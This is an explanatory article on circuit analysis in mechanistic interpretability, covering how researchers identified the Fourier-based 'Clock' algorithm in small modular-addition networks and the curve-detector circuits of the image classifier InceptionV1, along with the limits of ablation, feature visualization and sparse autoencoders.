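# Circuit analysis of neural networks: how learned algorithms such as modular addition are identified

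## What it means to find the algorithm inside a network

Circuit analysis is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to find out which algorithm the network has learned. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by the computations inside it. Circuit analysis took its present form with *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image-recognition networks by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues in the online journal Distill. In its best-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a small network uses to add numbers modulo 113, which they described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

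Networks need this kind of study because nobody programs the methods they use. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the training examples and the training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until it gives the right answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need not understand the resulting mechanism and almost never do.

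Clock arithmetic shows why you can't tell a machine's method from its answers alone. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2, because 14 wraps round to 2. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 ≡ 2 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus, often written p in the general case. A machine could look up the answer in a table of all 144 pairs of numbers from 0 to 11. It could add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more. Or it could turn a pointer through eight twelfths of a circle, then another six twelfths, and read off where the pointer stops.

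Testing a network on pairs held back from training can rule out one of these possibilities. If the network answers them correctly, it must have more than a table of the training examples, which would have no entry for the new pairs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as the difference between storing cases and having a principle that generates them. But no test of answers can show whether the network uses subtraction or the pointer, because the two take different steps to the same answer on all 144 pairs.

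### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products, often with a constant. A fixed nonlinear function turns this sum, called the pre-activation, into the neuron's output, or activation. Many networks use ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 5 has a pre-activation of 1 and outputs 1. If it receives 3 and 8, the pre-activation is −2 and it outputs 0. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and a stack of fully connected layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Without a nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

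Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe a network that adds modulo 67 with one layer of 24 neurons. The network receives numbers as labels, so nothing in the set-up marks 8 as the neighbour of 9. Each number from 0 to 66 has its own list of 24 weights, called its embedding. To compute 8 + 6, the network adds the two numbers' lists entry by entry, applies ReLU to the 24 results, and compares the outcome with 67 further lists, one for each possible answer. Each comparison yields a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is the prediction. The network has 2 × 67 × 24 = 3,216 weights in total.

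Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct answers. Many training runs add weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. This favours methods that get the answers right with small weights. In the experiments of Pearce and colleagues, networks with too little weight decay never did more than memorise the training examples.

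The modulo-113 network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and keeps a list of numbers for each position, and its components add their outputs to that list. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant the other positions are to the current one, then copies over a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. An MLP then works on each position separately. For the input "a b =", attention has to bring information about a and b together at the equals sign, where the network gives its answer.

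### Features and circuits

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a numerical function of the input. In practice, this means a direction in a layer, which is a fixed weighted combination of the layer's neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The simplest direction is a single neuron, but analysts also need combinations because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A feature becomes interesting when it tracks a property that somebody can name, such as the presence of a curve in an image. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to have a causal effect on the behaviour that goes with the property, so a direction does not qualify if an observer can merely read the property from it.

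A circuit is a subgraph of the trained network, made of features and the weights between them, that performs an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues also allow whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and these larger units suit large models. In a network of a few thousand weights, analysts can work with neurons, directions and individual weights.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) borrows three levels of understanding from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These levels give "finding the algorithm" a fairly definite meaning. Researchers who train a network to do modular addition already know the problem, because they chose it, and they can inspect every weight. To find the algorithm, they have to work out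 the procedure and which weights perform each step.

### Waves over the inputs

In the trained modulo-67 network of Pearce and colleagues, each neuron's weights rise and fall several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66. Sine and cosine waves describe such patterns. A wave of frequency k repeats k times over the inputs 0 to p − 1, so each step from one input to the next advances it by the angle w = 2πk/p. Its value at input n is cos(wn), or sin(wn) if the wave is shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

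The pair (cos(wn), sin(wn)) is a point on a circle, and the inputs n and n + p fall on the same point, so waves suit modular arithmetic. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The discrete Fourier transform takes any list of p numbers, x₀ to xₚ₋₁, and reports how much of each wave the list contains. For each frequency k it gives two coefficients:

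cosine part = (2/p) × the sum of xₙ cos(2πkn/p) over all n

sine part = (2/p) × the sum of xₙ sin(2πkn/p) over all n

(The factor is 1/p for k = 0, and for k = p/2 when p is even.) The products add up if the list rises and falls in step with the wave, and cancel otherwise.

Suppose a neuron's weights for the inputs 0 to 11 are 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0. The cosine wave of frequency 3 repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. Multiplying each weight by the wave's value at that input gives six products of 2 and six of 0. They sum to 12, so the cosine part is (2/12) × 12 = 2. At frequency 1, the non-zero products are 2, −1, −1, 2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. The other frequencies cancel too, so the Fourier transform reduces the twelve weights to a single wave of frequency 3 and height 2.

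A neuron that had memorised something about input 0 alone might produce a list with a 2 at that input and zeros everywhere else. The cosine part of this list is 1/3 at every frequency from 1 to 5. An isolated entry spreads across the whole spectrum, while a regular pattern is concentrated at a few frequencies, which is why analysts of modular arithmetic use the Fourier transform so early. They need only about half the frequencies, since k and p − k give the same cosine at whole-number inputs. For p = 113, that leaves 56 frequencies, apart from the constant k = 0.

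### From a pattern to a tested explanation

Researchers usually begin by looking for structure in the weights and activations, which sometimes reveals much about the network's method. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on rows of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s; the other 27 digits are irrelevant. While the network was memorising its 1,200 training rows, it had large weights on all thirty inputs. By the time it answered new rows correctly, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to very low values. But structure can also mislead. In another of their experiments, a small modular-addition network trained without weight decay began to generalise, then switched to memorising with periodic embeddings. Periodic patterns in the weights are therefore a reason to suspect a periodic algorithm, but not proof of one.

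The next step is to propose a candidate algorithm specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the hypothesis that the network turns a and b into angles and adds them predicts that quantities varying as cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) appear somewhere before the output, while the hypothesis that the network "uses periodicity" predicts very little. Even an elegant candidate is only a guess at this stage, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have commonly presented such hypotheses as conclusions.

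Analysts then fit the predicted formula to the network's actual values and usually measure the fit by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the mean. If the six zeros among the twelve weights above were actually 0.5 three times and −0.5 three times, the squared distances from the mean would total 25.5. The formula 2cos(wn), with k = 3, would miss by 0.5 on those six inputs, so its squared errors would total 1.5 and it would explain 1 − 1.5/25.5, or about 94 percent, of the variance. A high fraction shows that the formula tracks the quantity, but not that the later layers use that quantity. The remaining 6 percent could still matter where two logits are close together.

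Interventions test whether the network uses the proposed computation. In an ablation, the analyst removes part of the computation, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as zero or its average, and checks how the output changes. The part is necessary if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. A more demanding test replaces the real activations with the values given by the formula. If performance holds up, whatever the formula leaves out contributed little to the task.

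These conclusions hold only for the conditions of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate for a missing one on different inputs, and that interventions can push activations outside the range the network normally produces. A network may then fail because the activations are abnormal rather than because it has lost a particular piece of information. The choice of replacement also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation scores are sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers run the tests.

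Analysts can also check a proposed algorithm by building it by hand. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit this way and compared its responses with those of the original. Rebuilding is a good way to expose gaps in an explanation. Pearce and colleagues worked out a circular construction for modular addition and found that it does not give exact answers with ReLU but provably does with a squaring function instead. By itself, a hand-built circuit shows only that the algorithm works and fits into a network of that shape. To learn whether the trained network runs the algorithm, the analyst has to compare the two sets of weights or put the hand-built circuit into the original network.

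### A part that matters and a part that computes

The most common mistake in interpreting an ablation is to conclude that a part performs a task because the network fails without it. Jonas and Kording illustrated the problem with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers. They removed transistors one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game needs and another does not. It would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it.

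*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that if a component matters to everything a neural network does, it will also show up in a test of any one behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates the question of whether a component causes a behaviour from the question of which algorithm links input to output.

An interchange test, in which the analyst swaps activations between two inputs, comes closer to answering the second question. Suppose she believes that a group of neurons carries the sum on the 12-hour clock. She runs the network on 8 + 6, copies the group's activations, and pastes them in while the network works on 3 + 4. If she is right, and the rest of the network takes the sum from this group alone, the output should change from 7 to 2. If the group only supplies later layers with signals of a suitable size, the swap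 might still spoil the answer, but there would be no particular reason for the output to be 2.

A group that holds the two inputs separately would also pass this test, so she must also check that 8 + 6 and 5 + 9, which share the answer 2, produce matching activations in the group. Even then, her explanation may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several circuits and several algorithms that each fitted the same network perfectly.

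### Why researchers choose small tasks

Researchers picked modular addition, which has little practical use for a neural network, because the correct answers are all known and mathematicians have already worked out candidate algorithms to test. There are also few enough inputs to try them all, with 4,489 pairs when the modulus p is 67 and 12,769 when it is 113. An analyst who claims that a formula describes the network can check it on every pair, instead of relying on a sample that might miss unusual inputs. This is impossible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to list.

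A small network is also easier to explain completely. The modulo-67 network has only 3,216 weights, so a researcher can plot them all on one page and account for every one. Pearce and colleagues compare such networks to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, because they are small enough to map connection by connection and take little enough compute to train by the thousand.

Ablation is easier to interpret in a network that performs only one task. Jonas and Kording suggest that they might have learned more from their transistor experiment if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game. A network that only adds modulo p is close to that case. Researchers can also write a known algorithm into a network's weights and test whether their methods recover it.

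Knowing that a network performs a simple task doesn't reveal how it does so. People might do modular addition with ordinary carrying, but Sharkey and colleagues note in their review that the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that relying on toy networks may favor methods that fail on larger models and produce true statements about network structure that are of little immediate use.

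## Curve detectors in an image network: the Distill circuits programme

Circuit analysis began with InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories, rather than with small tasks. In March 2020, the journal Distill opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles whose contributors would try to understand every neuron in the network and its connections. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which they considered a large but manageable number for a group effort.

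The thread ran until April 2021 and had nine articles. Many of the authors worked in OpenAI's Clarity team, including Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Ludwig Schubert. A typical article covered one circuit or one small family of neurons, a much narrower topic than machine-learning papers usually cover. Distill invited experts in neighbouring fields to comment critically, ran the discussion in an open Slack channel and told readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

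### Three speculative claims

The opening essay, *Zoom In*, claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can understand both. It also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, a hypothesis called universality.

Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but Schwann was wrong that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They thought circuit research could continue if universality did not hold, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of important networks and hope that these did not change every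 year.

Sceptics already disputed the claim about features. They suspected that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that a neuron reported to detect dog heads, for example, really responded to fur. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose curves as a test case that might settle at least part of the dispute. Curves are only a little more complicated than edges, which nearly everyone agrees that networks detect. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons thought to detect them are only a few layers from the input.

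### What the curve neurons respond to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of activations, one for each patch of the image. Ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. They respond slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

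Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four rest on the neurons' behaviour, and Cammarata and colleagues developed those four in detail.

One piece of evidence that these neurons detect curves comes from feature visualization. The analyst starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. For the curve neurons this always produced curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. "Zoom In" treats the result as evidence of a causal link between curves and the neuron's activation, because each change to the image was made to increase that activation.

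An image generated to activate a neuron may be unlike anything the neuron normally receives, so the researchers also looked at photographs from the training data. They focused on neuron 3b:379, which has an activation above zero in 11 percent of cases. The photographs that activated it most strongly had clear curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activated it more weakly had curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and those with the most negative pre-activations had curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

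Many of the strongest examples were clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gave its exact contribution to the neuron's pre-activation. An image made from these contributions showed the curves in the photograph.

Without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. The categories separated fairly cleanly by activation, but strong activations are so rare that most images in the curve category seemed to fall where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The authors attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

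They therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron outputs 1 for each of ten images and 50 for another, that last image supplies 50 of the total of 60. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's total output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the other 45 percent to labelling errors and noisy images, and their visualizations revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This is good evidence that curves make the neuron fire strongly, but it rests on one person's judgement of one neuron, so it is weaker evidence that nothing else affects it.

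Artificial drawings gave the researchers more control, letting them vary the orientation and radius of simple curves. The most effective curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the training images. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle activated the neurons somewhat, as might be expected if a straight edge counts as a curve of infinite radius. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

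In the last of the behavioural tests, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron and recorded the activations of the whole family. Each neuron's activation formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. Neuroscientists call a plot of activation against orientation a tuning curve. The ten neurons' preferred orientations are spread unevenly around the full circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers thought that some other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

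### The challenge to feature visualization

The first of these tests relies on feature visualization. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) later showed that a network's owner can make feature visualizations show almost anything.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 whose output unit responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization depicts a doughnut. A classifier in the circuit distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualization, and it feeds two intermediate ReLU units, one carrying the feather signal and the other the doughnut signal. For a photograph, the classifier pushes the doughnut unit's pre-activation below zero, so only the feather signal gets through. For an artificial image, it blocks the feather signal instead. They used such circuits to scramble the visualizations of the entire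 last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to the Distill work because it also used an unmodified network. They took visualizations of InceptionV1's last-layer units, each of which stands for a known category, and fed them back into the network. If the image made for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of other categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

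They also proved a general limit on what visualizations can show. A visualization approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, but many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. Someone who knows only these two points cannot reliably predict the activation for a new image, or even whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if they know that the unit belongs to a neural network. Similarly, knowing the location and height of a country's highest and lowest points is not enough to work out the altitude of a particular town.

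The case for curve detectors does not rest on feature visualizations alone. Cammarata and colleagues had already warned that a neuron might behave quite differently below its maximum, so they turned to photographs and drawings. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They note that Olah and his co-authors had also advised combining methods. In the unmodified network, Geirhos and colleagues tested only visualizations of the last layer, whereas curve neurons are a few layers from the input.

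However, the seven arguments are less independent than they look. Cammarata and colleagues relied on optimised images again when they ruled out the clock detector and when they explained away the images that Cammarata had labelled as curveless. The arguments based on drawings, rotated photographs and weights don't have this weakness.

### How small curves make a large one

The curve neurons in layer 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, 3a. Olah and colleagues examined how one early curve detector in 3a connects to one full curve detector in 3b with the same orientation. Each activation in 3b depends on a 5 × 5 patch of positions in 3a, so 25 weights link the two neurons, and an analyst can display them as a small image.

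In that picture, the positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore fires when the early detector finds a short piece of curve at each point along the arc.

This arrangement lets the full detector respond to an arc but not to a repeating texture. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five of the 25 weights lie on the arc and equal 4, while the other twenty equal −1. If the early detector outputs 3 at the five arc positions and 0 elsewhere, the pre-activation is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. If a repeating texture makes the early detector output 3 everywhere, the arc still contributes 60, but the other twenty positions subtract 60, so the pre-activation is 0 and the full detector does not activate.

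Early detectors for curves that face the opposite way connect to the full detector through negative weights all along the arc, so such curves suppress it. When the early and full detectors have close but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that matches better. Across the full detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. The Distill researchers call this property equivariance. It saves a great deal of work, because an explanation of one curve neuron largely explains the others.

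These weights are the fifth of the seven arguments, and the sixth is that later neurons use the curve detectors for tasks where curves are useful, such as detecting circles and spirals. But this account is simplified. InceptionV1 connects these layers through an intermediate step with few neurons, and the 25 weights are calculated by multiplying two sets of weights and ignoring the ReLU between them. There are also many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

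### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The seventh argument was a reconstruction of the curve detectors, which Olah (2020) described in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In this "clean room" exercise, the weights came from an understanding of the algorithm rather than from copying the trained network. The finished circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Its early layers detect edges, which later layers combine into lines and small curves, then into full curves.

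In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2021) tested the artificial neurons on the same kind of drawn curves as before. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial neurons were less tolerant of different colours and textures.

The reconstruction closely matches the original network on drawings, which supports the proposed algorithm. The support is weaker for photographs, because a test on drawings can't rule out that the small weights left out of the explanation help the original network detect curves in cluttered, coloured scenes.

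### Frequency contrasts and dog heads

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the researchers had not expected. Fifteen neurons in layer 3a respond when one side of their patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as where a hummingbird's head feathers meet a blurred background. This finding addresses a possible objection that curves are an easy case because people would have guessed in advance that an image network detects them.

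High-low frequency detectors are built from neurons in the layer below, some of which respond to fine patterns in general and others to coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-pattern group on one side of its receptive field and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the coarse-pattern group. In the next layer, these detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Boundary neurons mostly ignore which side has the fine detail, which makes sense because a boundary can have fine detail on either side.

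The dog-head circuit spans four layers and detects something much more abstract than a curve. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. These form two parallel pathways that inhibit each other over three layers, and then other neurons respond to both directions. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

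Olah reported that when the researchers removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence for the explanation of the circuit than a general fall in accuracy would be, because the explanation predicts which images the network should misclassify.

High-low frequency detectors also provided some early evidence for universality. The Distill researchers found them in three other image networks, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. In the networks where they examined the weights, the detectors again combined a fine-pattern component with a coarse-pattern one. *Zoom In* had suggested a more ambitious test, finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in animals.

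Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found similar neurons in mice. They used a model of the recorded neurons to generate varied images that should excite each one, then tested the images in living animals. Some neurons responded to a fine texture in one part of their visual field, regardless of its exact position there, and to a coarse pattern in the other part. The paper describes the coarse pattern as fixed, whereas the neurons in InceptionV1 respond to smooth regions more generally.

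Curve circuits also appear outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that in an image transformer, line detectors combine into a curve detector, which combines with more line detectors to form a more complex curve detector. These findings support universality for simple visual features. Stricter tests of universality use many networks trained on the same mathematical task.

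### Neurons with several meanings

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80 percent in the early layers. One obstacle to understanding more was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no subtle property in common. Feature visualization of the unit produces separate patterns for whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodies.

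Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them affects 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. A positive weight might exist because car fronts are evidence for cars, but it also links cat legs to whatever else the second neuron responds to. An analyst can't adjust or explain one of these connections separately from the rest.

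Olah and colleagues found a clue to why polysemantic neurons form. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top of its patch with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they believe it allows a network to represent more features than it has neurons.

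Superposition works as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together. Suppose four neurons each mainly detect a different kind of dog and output 1 when it is present, while a car makes all four output 0.5. A later neuron gives each of the four a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from the total. A car then produces 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single dog produces 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the later neuron responds to the car but not to the dog. But two kinds of dog in the same patch also produce 0.5, so the neuron's output doesn't distinguish them from a car.

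This trade-off is more attractive in large layers. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored along these directions interfere with each other slightly, and analysts can no longer reliably explain the network one neuron at a time.

### Curve features between the neurons

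Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Its training penalises the total strength of the directions in use. Researchers hope that each direction has only one meaning, even if the original neurons have several.

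In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the layers that the Distill authors had studied most closely. She tested the resulting features on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between them. The network therefore represents curves at those orientations across several neurons, so inspecting neurons individually will miss them.

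Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. She suspected this last feature was an error of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the analyst chooses. Gorton calls her paper a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey.

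Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, have since questioned in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) whether separate directions are the right units. A curve's orientation can take any value around a circle, and they argue that the network represents it as a manifold, a continuous set of points in the space of activations. On this view, the ten curve neurons all read from the same manifold, and the extra features that Gorton found need not be ten or twenty additional separate units.

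Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder but switches directions on and off in small groups, so that an object with two or more dimensions can be represented whole. They first tried it on artificial data containing known shapes such as circles and spheres. The new method reproduced between 93 and 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution, against about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which broke the shapes into fragments. This makes it plausible that earlier autoencoders also fragmented the curves in InceptionV1, although artificial data built from manifolds will favour a method designed to find them.

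The original finding still stands, since the ten neurons respond to curves and get their input from detectors of smaller curves. But the answer to how many curve features there are has changed. Cammarata and colleagues counted neurons, Gorton counted directions, and if Fel and colleagues are right, there is one feature with a continuous range of values.

### From images to transformers

By the time the Distill thread ended, transformers had become the main architecture for language models, and much of the toolkit did not carry over directly. Tuning curves for curve detectors were made by rotating images, and text has no equivalent of rotation. The weights between two neurons in an MLP cannot be viewed as an image, and InceptionV1 has no counterpart to attention heads.

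In December 2021, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic started a successor series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In its first paper, they began with transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs and at most two layers, so that they could write the whole computation as a sum of separate paths from input to output. In the two-layer networks, they identified heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Neel Nanda, a co-author, later applied the approach to a one-layer transformer that had an MLP and had learned to add modulo 113.

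## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a 2022 forum post by Nanda and Lieberum, first described the modulo-113 network's algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues presented fuller tests in their 2023 paper. Early in the project, Lieberum noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic. Nanda then worked backwards from the weights to the algorithm, which he had not thought of beforehand. This is slight evidence for the explanation, because he can't have been looking for a method he already expected to find.

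### The network and its training

The network takes "a b =" as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign. Each number has an embedding of 128 learned values, and the single layer has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. The network has about 227,000 weights, roughly seventy times as many as the modulo-67 network described earlier.

Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. They used strong weight decay and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network soon got the training pairs right but reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the unseen pairs only after around 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking. The analysis below concerns the finished network.

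Most of the tests use the loss because accuracy is too coarse a measure for a network that makes almost no mistakes. The network's logits give a probability for each of the 113 answers, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over pairs. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The finished network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998 percent for the correct answer.

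### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues called the network's method Fourier multiplication, but researchers now usually call it the Clock algorithm. It places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and checks which answer lies at the resulting angle. Because the network has no operation for adding angles, it has to work with their sines and cosines, which takes four steps.

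The embedding first represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some frequency k. This is the easy part for the network, because the embedding is a lookup table with a separate entry for each number. Training can store any 113 values in it, including those of a cosine wave.

The attention heads and the MLP then have to produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Two standard identities show how:

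cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This is the difficult step, because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Weighted sums can't do that, so the network must use its nonlinear parts.

Next, the output weights score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

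This also contains products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c, so the network can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum of two values it has already computed. If c is the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. When p is prime, every other candidate scores less than 1. The algorithm doesn't need to check whether the total has reached p, because a + b and a + b − p are the same point on the circle.

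Finally, the network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

A small case with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4 shows the whole calculation. The correct answer is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for the number 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for the number 4. The identities then give:

cos(w(a + b)) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

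sin(w(a + b)) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. Candidate 2 therefore scores (−0.223)² + 0.975² = 1. Candidate 3 has coordinates −0.901 and 0.434, so it scores 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623. The table gives the scores of all seven candidates at each frequency.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
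| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but two other candidates score 0.62, and which two depends on the frequency. Candidates 1 and 3, for example, score high at k = 1 and low at k = 3. When the network adds the three rows, the correct answer totals 3 and every other candidate totals −0.5.

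### Why one frequency is not enough

At p = 7, a single frequency separates the best two answers by 0.38. At p = 113, the points on the circle are much closer together, and the gap shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. A higher frequency doesn't widen the gap. Since 113 is prime, changing the frequency k only rearranges the same 113 points, so some answer is always one small step from the correct one.

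At frequency 14, for instance, the wrong answers that score highest are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. They score 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answers score −0.990, so adding the two frequencies nearly cancels their scores. Answers that are off by 16 score high at both frequencies, 0.994 and 0.962, but frequency 52 gives them about −0.65.

The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.59. The gap would be about 2.4, more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency.

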